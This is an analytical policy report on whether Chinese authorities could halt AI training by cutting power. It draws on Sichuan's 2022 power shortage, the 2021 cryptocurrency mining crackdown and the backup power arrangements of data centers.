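Sichuan gets about 80% of its electricity from hydropower. In the summer of 2022 it had too little water and too much demand for cooling. Rainfall was 30% below normal in July and 60% below in August, according to the Reuters report in Business Day. *Dual extremes led to severe power shortage in Sichuan, China* (Han and Chia, 2022) reports that air conditioning, usually 20% to 25% of electricity use at the peak, rose to between 40% and 50%. Peak demand was more than 25% higher than a year earlier.

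The province had little backup capacity. Over five years its peak load had grown by 43%, while the capacity that dispatchers could use on demand had grown by only 11%. The government had limited new coal plants for environmental reasons.

In the main order, Sichuan's economic and information department and State Grid's provincial subsidiary told all industrial users in 19 of the province's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, China Daily's *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (2022) reports. The order left out only the city of Panzhihua and the Liangshan Yi autonomous prefecture. China Daily dates the notice to a Monday, the first day of the stoppage, so the factories had very little warning.

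| Date in August 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 | Factories begin a six-day stoppage |
| 16 | A large shopping complex in Chengdu, the provincial capital, turns off its outdoor lights |
| 17 | Chengdu's metro dims its stations and reduces air conditioning |
| 18 | Caixin reports that power cuts have spread to households |
| 21 | Factories are due to restart, but the province declares its highest level of power emergency |
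| 22 | Caixin reports that the authorities have extended the stoppage |
| 24 | State Grid says it is sending Sichuan 130 million kWh a day from other regions |

Han and Chia estimate that the suspended users had a load of nearly 7 GW. They also estimate that 3% of the province's peak in 2025 would be about 2 GW, which implies a peak of roughly 67 GW. The order therefore removed load equal to about a tenth of that peak. A cut of the same size today would be enough to stop about seventy data centers of 100 MW each.

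The six-day factory shutdown did not keep power cuts from reaching homes, as Caixin's *Southwest China Power Cuts Spread to Households* (2022) reported on the fourth day. The authorities also limited electricity in offices and shopping centers, according to *Drought leads to hydropower production issues and restrictions on electricity use* (2022), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. On the Sunday when factories should have reopened, the province raised its emergency response to the top level, and manufacturers told Caixin that they had to stay shut (*Southwest Chinese Province Extends Factory Power Cuts*, 2022). Han and Chia describe the extension as another few days.

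The reports differ on whom the order affected. China Daily says it applied to all industrial users, whereas Han and Chia describe users in energy-intensive sectors and BOFIT mentions factories with heavy electricity use. According to Business Day, the electronics assembler Foxconn and the battery manufacturer CATL were among the companies that had to close or reduce output in Sichuan and neighboring Chongqing. BOFIT adds makers of semiconductors and cars. These examples support the broader version, since assembling electronics uses far less electricity than smelting aluminum.

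Chinese officials normally go to great lengths to support these companies. CATL supplies much of the country's electric-car industry, and semiconductors are a national priority. Their strategic importance did not keep their plants open when homes were short of power. An AI developer would be taking a risk if it relied on its standing with Beijing to protect it in a shortage, although officials might treat it better than a factory if they classed its data center as a service.

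### The power that Sichuan kept exporting

Sichuan normally sends about a third of its electricity to other provinces, much of it to Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang over ultra-high-voltage lines. It kept exporting at least some of this electricity during the stoppage. Provincial governments negotiate the export contracts for a year or several years at a time, and Han and Chia say it may not be possible to adjust them immediately. Reuters reports that the grid usually gives such contracts priority.

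So a factory in Chengdu could be shut down while the grid carried Sichuan's hydropower to users in Shanghai, presumably including data centers. State Grid was also sending an average of 5.4 GW into Sichuan, nearly as much as the load of the closed factories. Provincial officials could shut down users in the province within a day, but they could not decide alone where its power went.

The drought affected the east as well. Shanghai turned off the lights on the Bund, its riverfront, and some of the provinces of Jiangsu, Anhui and Zhejiang restricted factories, according to BOFIT. If officials had held back hydropower to cut off a distant data center, they would have caused the same kind of general shortage. Local authorities in the area receiving the power would then have decided who lost it, and they would probably have started with street lighting and steelworks.

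### Why Sichuan's data centers left so little trace

The evidence on data centers is thinner for Sichuan than for 2021. GDS Holdings, which operated in both Chengdu and Chongqing, held its quarterly call with investors on 23 August, while the factories were still closed. Its managers mentioned neither Sichuan nor backup power (GDS Holdings, 2022). They complained about hot weather, which made cooling less efficient, and about electricity prices, which had reached the permitted maximum of 20% above the old tariff in the company's main markets. An analyst asked how much power was reducing the company's margins, but the answer was about an investment fund instead.

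The next quarter included the whole stoppage, but GDS Holdings (2022) attributed that quarter's rise in its electricity bill to newly occupied space and the usual summer increase.

There are four plausible reasons for this silence:

- The order did not apply to data centers. It covered industrial users, and a company that rents out server space is a service business. Shanghai's plans treat such companies as commercial users.
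- The company's sites in the region had an exemption, for example because they served banks, telecom operators or government offices.
- The sites lost some grid power and ran on generators, as others had in 2021.
- Something happened, but it was too small to mention.

The last of these is plausible. If a 10 MW data center in Chengdu had run on diesel for ten days, it would have used 2.4 million kWh, at a cost of about 4.7 million yuan at the 2021 price. That would have added about 0.25% to GDS's cost of revenue of 1.87 billion yuan that quarter. A manager with 30 minutes to talk about lockdowns, slower customers and a billion-dollar fund could easily leave it out.

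Still, the classification of data centers is probably the main reason. The wording of the order supports this, and an ordinary commercial data center in Chengdu more likely than not had no legal duty to stop on 15 August. If so, it would have faced the milder limits on offices and shops, which mostly concerned lighting, opening hours and air conditioning. Exemptions may also have protected some sites, but a service business outside the order wouldn't have needed one.

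The fact that one operator did not mention power cuts does not show that every data center in Sichuan kept running. Households lost power without being on any list, and a server room in an office building could have lost it too. A small company with a few racks and no generator does not hold quarterly calls, so an outage there could have gone unreported.

### From a whole industry to one site

The two shortages are good evidence that provinces can act fast. Sichuan took about 7 GW off the grid with a day's notice or less, and thousands of companies complied even though they expected to lose money. If the order had covered data centers, they would probably have been no harder for the grid company to disconnect than a battery factory.

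The evidence for singling out one data center is much weaker. Sichuan's officials needed to know only which customers were industrial and where they were, which any billing system can show. They did not need to know what a plant was making that week, and billing records would not have let them locate a particular training run.

Power cuts are also easier to impose when everyone bears the same loss. A factory owner in Chengdu could see that his competitors had closed too and that the power was going to people who needed air conditioning at 40°C. An AI company that had to shut down while its rivals in the next province kept training would have more reason to appeal to friends in government, and the local officials who had brought it to the province might well take its side.

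GDS and VNET could also comply with the cuts by running on diesel, without shutting down any servers. To stop the computing, officials would also have to forbid the generators, and none of the orders in either year shows them doing so to a data center.

The stoppages were also short. Sichuan's lasted days, and the 2021 crisis had largely passed within about two months, with most users losing power for only part of that time. A developer that lost ten days could resume from its last checkpoint. The longest stoppages ended because keeping factories closed was so costly, and the same pressure would probably build if a province tried to keep a large data center shut for months.

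Chinese companies did not run training clusters of today's size during either shortage. Chindata's 15 data centers averaged about 25 MW of computing each. A campus of several hundred megawatts would be a far more tempting target for an official who had to cut 7 GW of demand within days, because cutting off a handful of such campuses could achieve a large part of the reduction.

### Compulsory cuts since 2022

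It is uncertain whether any province has since ordered cuts as large as those of 2021 or those in Sichuan. The largest calls on record for Shanghai in 2025 and the northern Hebei call of August 2026 relied on volunteers, which fits the order of steps in the 2023 Measures. But these are only two regions, and a province that quietly stopped a few smelters during a dry winter would attract much less attention than Sichuan did.

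The conditions behind both shortages have changed somewhat. Since October 2021 coal plants have been able to pass on more of their fuel costs, so they have less reason to hold back power when coal is expensive. Sichuan planned up to 4.63 GW of new gas-fired plants by 2025, nearly four times what it had, and a demand response program of about 2 GW, according to Han and Chia. Together these would almost cover the 7 GW the province took from its factories. It also expected three more ultra-high-voltage lines from the north-west.

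But demand has been growing too. If Sichuan's peak load kept rising by 43% every five years, it would gain more than 25 GW by 2027, about four times the new gas plants and the demand response program combined. Peng and Dong expected the risk of shortages to persist because peaks were getting sharper, wind and solar output varied with the weather, and Beijing restricted new coal plants.

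## The 2021 cut-off of cryptocurrency mines

In the spring and summer of 2021, Chinese provinces shut down most of the country's cryptocurrency mines, partly by ordering power companies to stop supplying them. This is the closest precedent for deliberately halting computing by cutting off its electricity.

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized computers that guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle. A correct guess earns new coins in a digital currency such as bitcoin. Like a data center, a mine runs thousands of machines day and night at nearly constant power, all of which becomes heat.

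### From Inner Mongolia to Sichuan

Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, acted first. On 9 March three regional departments issued a notice on meeting the new five-year targets under dual control, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021). The region would close its existing mines in April and approve no new ones. Mines used a lot of electricity and added little to local GDP, so closing them could improve the region's energy figures with little loss of output.

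The central government intervened on 21 May, apparently more worried about finance than energy. The State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee raised a crackdown on bitcoin trading and mining at a meeting, according to The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban*. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) makes the stronger claim that the committee banned mining. Provinces treated the statement as an order, whatever its exact legal force.

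Four days later, Inner Mongolia proposed eight measures that went beyond electricity. Data centers, power plants and industrial parks would no longer be allowed to provide miners with power or premises, Forkast reported. Telecom and internet companies that mined would lose a business license, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reports that the region had just opened a platform where the public could report mines.

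According to CriptoNoticias, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan also acted before Sichuan, but their measures were not all equally strict. Fortune's *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (2021) described Yunnan's as only "sort of" a ban.

Sichuan had been lenient until then, presumably because it generates more hydropower in the rainy season than it can easily use or export. Ye and Feng reported in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies* that on Friday 18 June the province ordered local authorities to "clean up and terminate" mining. According to China Daily (2021), the province's development and reform commission and its energy administration had found 26 suspected mines and would close any that inspectors confirmed.

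Forkast, citing unnamed sources quoted by the Chinese outlet PANews, reported that State Grid's provincial subsidiary had identified the 26 sites and that local governments had until 20 June, two days after the order, to check and close them. It also reported that power generation companies had to search for miners among their own customers and stop supplying them immediately. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that a former miner had confirmed the closure notice. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) mentions a second deadline, 25 June, for completing inspections.

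The province presumably addressed its order to the generators because some mines took power directly from hydropower stations and the grid company could not disconnect them. Cutting off an AI campus with a direct green-power connection would require a similar order.

It is unclear how often power companies disconnected mines. Many owners probably switched off their own machines, because an owner who expected to be disconnected within days had good reason to start packing.

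### The national ban

The NDRC, the central bank and nine other bodies made the policy national in September. Their notice defines mining as the use of special machines to produce virtual currency, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The notice bans new projects and makes enforcement part of Beijing's energy-saving assessments of local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

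In October 2021 the NDRC said it would list mining among the industries to be eliminated, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021). The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the NDRC has since done so. The listing also puts mines among the first users to lose power in a shortage.

Officials then turned to electricity prices. In November, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei said the commission would consider punitive prices for miners who paid the cheap household rate, according to *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021). The commission's main targets were industrial-scale mines and state-owned entities that mined cryptocurrency.

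In 2022, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning commission told data center operators to check whether they or their customers were mining cryptocurrency, stop any mining they found, and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators who broke the pledge risked higher electricity prices and penalties under the city's credit system.

The authorities first prohibited cryptocurrency mining, then used their control over electricity, licenses and premises against anyone who continued. This did not require a power shortage. A government that wanted to stop AI training could use the same method and avoid the narrow conditions for orderly power use. It would have more trouble defining what it was banning, because the chips that train models have many other uses, while bitcoin machines can only mine.

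### What the Cambridge map measures

Miners measure computing power as hash rate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second. The usual source on where this computing takes place is a map by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge. It builds the map in three steps:

1. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards. The pool sees the internet address of each miner that connects.
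2. Three or four pools work out how much of their hash rate comes from each country, and in some cases each province. They send Cambridge only these totals.
3. Cambridge combines the totals, which cover 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate, and assumes that the rest has the same distribution.

The map therefore shows where miners appear to connect from. A proxy, such as a virtual private network, passes on traffic under its own address, so a miner who uses one appears at the proxy's location. One pool's data put so much mining in Zhejiang province that Cambridge reassigned it to other provinces. Germany and Ireland have shares of 3% and 2% on the map, though the researchers know of no meaningful mining in either country. Bitcoin Magazine adds that pools report their own data and can lie.

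Hashrate Index, an industry data service owned by the mining company Luxor, has newer estimates. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software that runs on them (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). The last two rows below come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026), so they are only roughly comparable with the Cambridge figures above them.

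| Period | China's share of world hash rate | Hash rate in China |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | not given |
| April 2021 | 46% | roughly 70 to 90 EH/s (estimate) |
| July and August 2021 | near zero | near zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 EH/s |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s |

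The estimate for April 2021 applies China's 46% share to a world total of 149 to 194 EH/s. The low end is the January average implied by Cambridge's figures for the United States, and the high end is close to the level before the ban.

China's share of the world's hash rate had already fallen a long way before any province acted, so the ban removed at most 46% of the global total. News reports did not reflect this decline, and in June Hong Kong Free Press still put China's share at nearly 80%.

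### How much of the fall was real

Neither the recorded fall to zero nor the sudden recovery can be entirely accurate. Miners who stayed in China that summer had an obvious reason to connect through foreign proxies, which made them appear in the data as miners in other countries. In September, China's recorded hash rate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, some had been mining all along and now felt safe enough to use Chinese proxies again.

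The worldwide total of computing power is a better check because it does not depend on miners' IP addresses. Analysts calculate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so machines behind proxies still count. The total fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, about 70% below its level before the ban. Proxies cannot explain that fall, so a great many machines must have stopped.

A 70% fall is more than China's whole share, though. Single-day totals are noisy because solving the puzzles is partly luck, and the map may have understated China's share in April. The lasting drop was probably closer to 50%. That would still mean most of China's machines were off for at least some days in late June and early July.

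By January 2022, mining in China had recovered to about 40 EH/s, roughly half its level before the ban. Some of these machines had never stopped, and others had restarted in secret. The orders therefore probably halted most mining in China for weeks and about half of it for more than six months, a considerable achievement given that thousands of owners had a strong reason to cheat.

### Where the machines went

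The American mining executive Fred Thiel told The Information that Chinese miners were selling their machines or moving them to places like Kazakhstan. He acknowledged that the ban helped his own company. The bitcoin network was issuing 900 coins a day in total, so whenever one miner stopped, the rest earned more.

The United States gained the most. Mathis (2021) reported in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* that the American share had reached 35.4% by the end of August, more than double its April level. According to Cambridge, American hash rate rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Not all of this increase came from China, since American companies were also installing new machines. Thiel's company alone planned to add 100,000 within a year.

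Kazakhstan's share of the world's hash rate rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August, though some of the machines counted there in August may have been in China, using proxies. Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked at 27 EH/s in October, before power failures and a week without internet forced miners to suspend work.

The world total recovered quickly. By early September it had risen by as much as 55% from its low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). By 21 December it had almost returned to its level before the ban, so the ban reduced worldwide mining for only about six months. A 2022 paper in *Joule* by De Vries and three colleagues, cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that the ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

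### The search for hidden mines

State Grid's list of 26 mines in Sichuan is the clearest sign that a grid company looked for them. How it compiled the list is not on record, but meter readings would have revealed a large mine registered as a warehouse. According to Cambridge, the miners who continued in secret avoided detection by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over small, scattered sites.

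Some mines had posed as cloud computing or data centers to escape regulation, Huanqiu reports. Electricity meters don't show what the computers in such a building are doing, which is probably why Shanghai asked data center operators to search their own halls and vouch for their customers.

In November 2021, higher authorities told Peking University that some of its computers were mining cryptocurrency (Peking University, 2021). The university checked and found that malware was responsible for most of the mining. A few infected computers hardly change a university's electricity use, so the authorities had most likely noticed the network traffic. Miners have to stay in contact with a pool, and an investigator can watch for connections to known pools. An AI training run leaves no comparable trace outside the building, so this method would be of little use against a hidden AI cluster.

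### Mining in China five years later

China still has about 115 EH/s of bitcoin mining, according to Philpot, the third most in the world after the United States and Russia. That is probably more computing power than it had before the ban, although the machines are now much more efficient and may use less electricity in total. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, equates 1.3 GW with up to 100 EH/s. At that ratio, China's mines draw about 1.5 GW, or about 8% of the average load of all the country's computing centers in 2025. Older machines would need more.

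TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that industry sources believe much of this is in Xinjiang, a region of over 1.6 million square kilometers with plenty of energy. Rumors of police raids there circulated in 2025, but the newsletter could not verify them.

A crackdown in Xinjiang that December shows how hard it is to measure enforcement from outside China. Jack Kong, a former co-chair of the mining-machine maker Canaan, claimed that about 100 EH/s had gone offline and that China had shut down at least 400,000 machines. Harper's industry sources supported his claim. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) looked at the pools one by one and found that two North American pools had lost about 200 EH/s while cold weather was causing power cuts in the United States. Pools of Chinese origin had lost about 100 EH/s, but they serve miners worldwide. Most of them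 recovered within days, and only one remained well down, by about 20 EH/s.

The lower figure is the better estimate of lasting closures. TheEnergyMag considers it plausible that this figure leaves out miners who switched off while inspectors were nearby and returned afterwards. The newsletter also suggests that officials had tolerated remote mines until some owners boasted about them on social media. If so, much of China's mining survived because enforcement was lax, and the 2021 ban is weaker evidence of what officials could achieve with sustained effort.

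Enforcement does seem to have had some effect since. From late 2025 to mid-2026, China's hash rate fell by about a fifth, while the world's fell by about 9% because mining bitcoin had become less profitable.

### How AI clusters differ from mines

| | Mines in 2021 | Large AI clusters | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political standing | Low, and soon an industry to eliminate | High, with central and local support | Harder |
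| Sites | Many, some small and hidden | Few and large | Easier |
| Hardware | Portable, works almost anywhere | Needs an expensive building | Easier |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between chips | Easier |
| Owners | Private miners and some state-owned entities | Mostly large companies and state bodies | Mixed |
| Backup supply | Usually little or none | Batteries and generators | Harder |

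Political standing is probably the most important difference between cryptocurrency mines and data centers. Beijing saw mining as a waste of energy and a financial risk, so officials lost little by closing mines. Inner Mongolia's government expelled the miners in 2021, and in October of that year it published a digital economy plan that promoted cloud computing and efficient computing infrastructure. In June 2026, Chongqing's city government announced that it would support clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at a joint base in Xinjiang, where inspectors had been searching for mines six months earlier.

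Local support can disappear quickly once Beijing decides against an industry, as happened in Sichuan. But the central government had never promoted mining, whereas halting AI training would require it to reverse its own policy.

Large AI computing centers would be much easier to find than cryptocurrency mines. Planners and grid companies know where China's few dozen large centers are, because each needed approvals and a large grid connection. A mine can be almost any size. Kong's and Harper's figures imply about 3 kW per machine, so a miner with 10 MW could divide it among 30 sheds of 100 machines each and lose hardly any output, because each machine works independently. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so splitting them among 30 sheds with ordinary internet connections would slow the work enormously.

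When the ban came, many mine owners also already knew how to pack up a mine and open it elsewhere. In 2020 they had moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during that season, according to Rauchs.

AI servers can also be moved by truck, but few other buildings could run them. Frances, in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites estimates by the investment firm CoinShares that infrastructure costs $0.7 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8 to $15 million for AI. An AI developer that lost its building would find it easier to move its checkpoint to an existing cluster than to move its servers. Miners have no equivalent of a checkpoint, because past guesses don't help with later ones, so they had to move their machines to keep earning.

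Technology companies and telecom operators are much less likely than anonymous miners to defy a direct order, because they have licenses, listed shares and other businesses to lose. But they also have better access to the officials who would give the order. Where an AI developer rents space from a data center, the authorities could make the landlord responsible, as Shanghai did with its pledges.

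A mine stops as soon as it loses power. Its owner loses only the income for the hours it is off, so batteries and generators are rarely worth buying. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can power down "in an instant", which he said the AI capacity replacing them cannot yet do. Luxor sells services to miners, so he has an interest in the comparison. The northern Hebei data centers whose operators volunteered in August 2026 needed only minutes. But a data center whose operator was unwilling could keep running on its batteries and generators.

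## Backup supply and private generation

An operator unwilling to shut down could keep computing after a power cut for a time that depends on its batteries, its generators and, above all, its fuel. Some newer sites also have a private line to a wind or solar farm, though probably few could run on that alone.

### From the first milliseconds to an empty tank

Suppose a dispatcher opens the breakers on every line into a data center that has full backup:

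1. Within milliseconds, the batteries of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over the servers.
2. The batteries also run the fans and water pumps, but usually not the chillers, which draw too much power. A tank of cold water can keep the halls cool in the meantime.
3. Diesel generators start, usually within a minute or two, and take over the whole site, including the chillers.
4. The generators run until they use up their fuel or break down.

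If the generators don't start, the servers can run only until the batteries are empty. That is normally long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down cleanly.

### The national design code

The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *Code for Design of Data Centers* (2017), better known as GB 50174, sorts data centers into three grades according to the harm an interruption would do. Two regional standards apply these grades to newer sites. The Guangdong Cloud Computing Application Association wrote *智算中心设计规范* (2025) for AI data centers, and the Ningxia Communications Society wrote *数据中心集群算电协同供配电系统建设规范* (2024) for clusters. Together the three documents give these requirements:

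| Grade | Harm from an interruption | Power equipment | Minimum battery time | Longest gap in supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vital economic loss or serious public disorder | At least two complete systems and two supply paths | 15 minutes | under 4 milliseconds |
| B | Considerable economic loss or public disorder | Spare units | 7 minutes | under 10 milliseconds |
| C | Anything less | No spares needed | none given | no limit |

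Grade A sites rely on duplicate supply, which the code defines as two circuits that count as independent for safety. This protects a site if one line fails, but not if the grid company disconnects both.

Under the Guangdong standard, the backup source at a Grade A site must be able to carry the site's maximum design load. The standard prefers diesel generators but also accepts a dedicated line from another part of the grid. Such a line would protect the operator well against faults but hardly at all against a deliberate power cut.

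The standard refers to GB 50174 for how many hours of fuel to keep on site, and designers usually quote 12 hours for Grade A data centers. Where deliveries are reliable, the tanks need only hold enough fuel to last until the next one, so the design depends on tankers being able to reach the site.

### Fuel for a 100 MW site

A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. A site drawing 100 MW therefore needs about 25,000 liters an hour:

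100,000 kW × 0.25 liters per kWh = 25,000 liters per hour

The table assumes tankers that hold 30,000 liters and the price of about 1.95 yuan per kWh implied by GDS's accounts for 2021.

| Running time | Diesel (liters) | Tanker loads | Cost (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 300,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 day | 600,000 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 1 week | 4.2 million | 140 | 33 |
| 30 days | 18 million | 600 | 140 |

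A frontier developer could afford the price, so the fuel deliveries are the weak point. Twenty tankers a day are hard to hide, and the authorities could easily turn them back. Without deliveries, an operator with 12 hours of fuel could last a day by halving its load, but it could not last a week at any useful level of computing.

The generators can run much longer than a full tank allows. Cummins (2025), an American engine maker, describes a backup plant it supplied for the Agricultural Bank of China's data center in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The first phase has 74 diesel sets in six systems, each of which includes one spare. Cummins gives the total capacity as 122.4 MW, or 1.8 MW for each of the 68 sets that are not spares. It says the sets passed a 168-hour continuous test at rated power.

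This is a vendor's account of its own product, but a week-long acceptance test is plausible for a bank. A 100 MW site would need about 56 diesel sets of the same size, plus spares. Running them for a month would be harder, because mechanics would have to service them in turn. UTA Pressbooks' *Diesel Generators* describes diesel sets as cheap to buy, expensive to fuel, and generally unsuitable for a constant load.

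### Whether AI halls have full backup

Banks back up everything because their customers expect to pay for things at any hour. Cloud companies do the same because they cannot easily tell which of their customers' servers could safely stop.

A hall that only trains models can tolerate an outage much better, because training can resume from the last checkpoint. If both supply lines failed for one hour a year, the hall would lose about 0.01% of its computing time, plus the time needed to repeat any work done since that checkpoint. Avoiding that loss is a poor return on nearly sixty diesel generators. However, the generators cost little compared with the chips, and an operator that may later use the hall for inference has reason to install them from the start.

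The Guangdong standard allows both choices. An operator can leave out backup for any load that does not need continuous power, which could include training servers, or build the whole hall to Grade C. China Unicom's provincial branch and a telecom design institute proposed the standard, and the local branches of China Telecom and China Mobile helped draft it, so it probably reflects what large operators find acceptable. But it is voluntary, and it is not evidence of what operators have built.

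Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment to data centers, surveyed 117 managers and experts in 2025, and 93% named the stability of their power supply as their main problem (林, 2025, *【2025WAIC】施耐德电气首发“算电协同”三层架构,破解AI数据中心能源困局*). Schneider listed three causes: the fluctuating load of AI centers, unreliable renewable supply, and limits on diesel backup in environmental approvals. The diesel limits suggest that some sites have fewer generators than their operators want. The published results do not give the share of AI load that has backup. Schneider also benefits when managers worry about their power supply.

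That share matters a great deal for a halt. For a 100 MW site, the main possibilities are roughly these:

| Load with backup | Diesel capacity | What happens to training after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 100 MW | It continues until the fuel runs out |
| Storage, network and some cooling | perhaps 20 MW | It stops when the batteries run down, after about 15 minutes |
| Only what the batteries carry | none | It stops within minutes, and so does everything else |

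In the middle case, the same 300,000 liters would last 60 hours, but the site would not train anything during that time. A site can therefore advertise a long backup time even if it cannot continue a training run on backup power.

Large campuses that telecom operators and landlords built for many customers probably have backup for nearly all their load, while some of the newest training halls may have much less. Elsewhere, data centers are still adding diesel generators. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that generator capacity at data centers rose from 20 GW in 2018 to 55 GW in 2024, and that Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 units by the end of 2025. Chinese officials could check how much backup a particular site has by counting its generators or looking up its environmental approval.

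### Private lines to wind and solar farms

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration set the rules for direct green-power connections in *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知* (May 2025). A connected plant may use wind, solar or biomass energy and serves a single user. The user, the generating company or both may invest in the plant, but grid companies may not. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026), 24 provincial-level regions issued rules for such projects.

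*Green Power Goes Direct to Multiple Users* (Tang, 2026) reports that the same two agencies allowed several users to share a connection in 2026. Inner Mongolia's September plan for shared connections gives priority to computing facilities, along with green hydrogen, ammonia and methanol. Shanghai, which has less room for wind and solar farms, aims for 500 MW of directly connected generation by 2030, about 1% of the city's record load.

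The rules distinguish two types of project. A grid-connected project joins the public grid at a single boundary, with its wind or solar plant on the user's side. An off-grid project has no electrical link to the public grid, and Inner Mongolia's January 2026 plan for single users requires such projects to be able to run on their own.

A grid-connected project must use at least 60% of its available renewable output itself, and that output must cover at least 30% of the site's yearly consumption, or 35% by 2030. GMT8 Press gives the same shares in its translation of the 2026 notice on shared connections. The public grid may therefore supply as much as 70% of the site's consumption.

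A data center can generate a large share of its yearly electricity and still depend on the grid. For a 100 MW data center, 30% of a year's electricity is about 263 million kWh. A solar farm of about 175 MW could produce this much if it ran for the equivalent of 1,500 full-output hours a year. It might produce more than the site needed at noon in June, but it would produce nothing at midnight.

Most solar and wind equipment also follows the grid's voltage and switches off when grid power is lost. To keep running, the site would need batteries and controls that can set the voltage themselves. The 2025 notice does not require grid-connected projects to have these, so if a dispatcher opened the breaker at the boundary, many sites would probably lose their private supply at the same moment as grid power.

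The notice also keeps grid-connected projects under dispatch. They must connect to the load management system or the dispatch system, depending on the services they provide, and the operator must make everything inside the project's boundary visible and controllable. The dispatcher must accept the project's own schedule for generating and using power unless a sudden event threatens the public grid. An alarming training run would not qualify as such an event.

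An off-grid site is much harder to shut down by cutting power, because the grid company has no breaker to open. Training a model there is also difficult. A 100 MW site running on wind and solar would need 1,200 MWh of storage to get through 12 hours without either. A developer could use less storage by pausing training on calm nights, but the chips would then sit idle. Ulanqab's direct connection has 45 MW of storage, which could not carry a 100 MW load on its own.

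### Zhongwei's solar farm and the plan to replace diesel

Zhongwei, the hub city in Ningxia, has one of the earliest direct connections. Xinhua reports that a 500 MW solar farm has supplied a China Mobile facility there since May 2026, and that the facility's work includes training and inference. A 1.5 GW wind farm 40 kilometers to the south was due to join the grid in September, mainly to supply power at night. The cluster has ten large data center parks and supports training and inference for 13 large AI models.

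A solar farm could not cover the facility's green share of over 80% without a lot of storage, and Xinhua mentions none. Much of the green power probably arrives over the public grid, under purchase contracts or with certificates. The operator of the two farms says they will be able to meet the cluster's annual demand, but matching demand over a year does not show that Zhongwei could run without the grid.

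Ningxia's plans for backup may matter more for a halt, because they could leave new data halls without diesel generators of their own. The Ningxia standard recommends "de-dieselization", in which a dedicated line from a nearby thermal or hydropower plant replaces the generators. The line stays live all year, and the site switches to it if both main supplies fail. State Grid's research institute in Ningxia and a thermal power company in Zhongwei helped write the standard, so the idea had support from firms that could build it. The standard took effect in January 2025, but it is a design recommendation and does not prove that anyone has built such a line.

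A data hall backed up by a line from a coal plant would be easier to stop than one with diesel generators, because it has no fuel of its own. Officials would also need the plant to open the breaker on that line, but large thermal plants already take orders from grid dispatchers. While the line stayed live, the hall could run for as long as the plant had coal, far longer than a diesel tank would last.

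The standard also suggests energy storage equal to at least 10% of the load. At a 100 MW site, that 10 MW could keep the network and data storage running, but not the chips. Operators may also use their batteries to save money. In 2024 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration proposed exploring the use of UPS equipment as storage for the grid, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *National Guidance on Reasonable Allocation of User-Side Energy Storage* (2024). A battery that had discharged through the evening peak would be of little help if power were cut at 10 p.m.

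Captive plants, which a company owns and runs mainly for its own use, could keep a site running the longest. The Ningxia standard allows gas turbines of up to 25 MW each as backup, so a 100 MW site would need at least four. They can run for months on pipeline gas, but the supplier can cut off the gas. Coal is easier to stockpile, and a plant with a month's supply could run that long without deliveries. However, national policy is moving away from captive plants. Under the 2025 notice, existing users with captive coal or gas plants may add a direct green-power connection only if they reduce the output of those plants.

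### Orders beyond the breaker

A grid company that opened every breaker would stop a site without generators in about 15 minutes. Other sites would need at least one more order:

| Supply behind the breaker | How long it could sustain full load | Further order for a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | About 15 minutes | None |
| Diesel generators | About 12 hours, or weeks with deliveries | Ban fuel deliveries, or order the operator to switch the generators off |
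| Standby line from a power plant | As long as the plant runs | Order the plant to disconnect the line |
| Captive gas turbines | As long as gas arrives | Close the gas supply |
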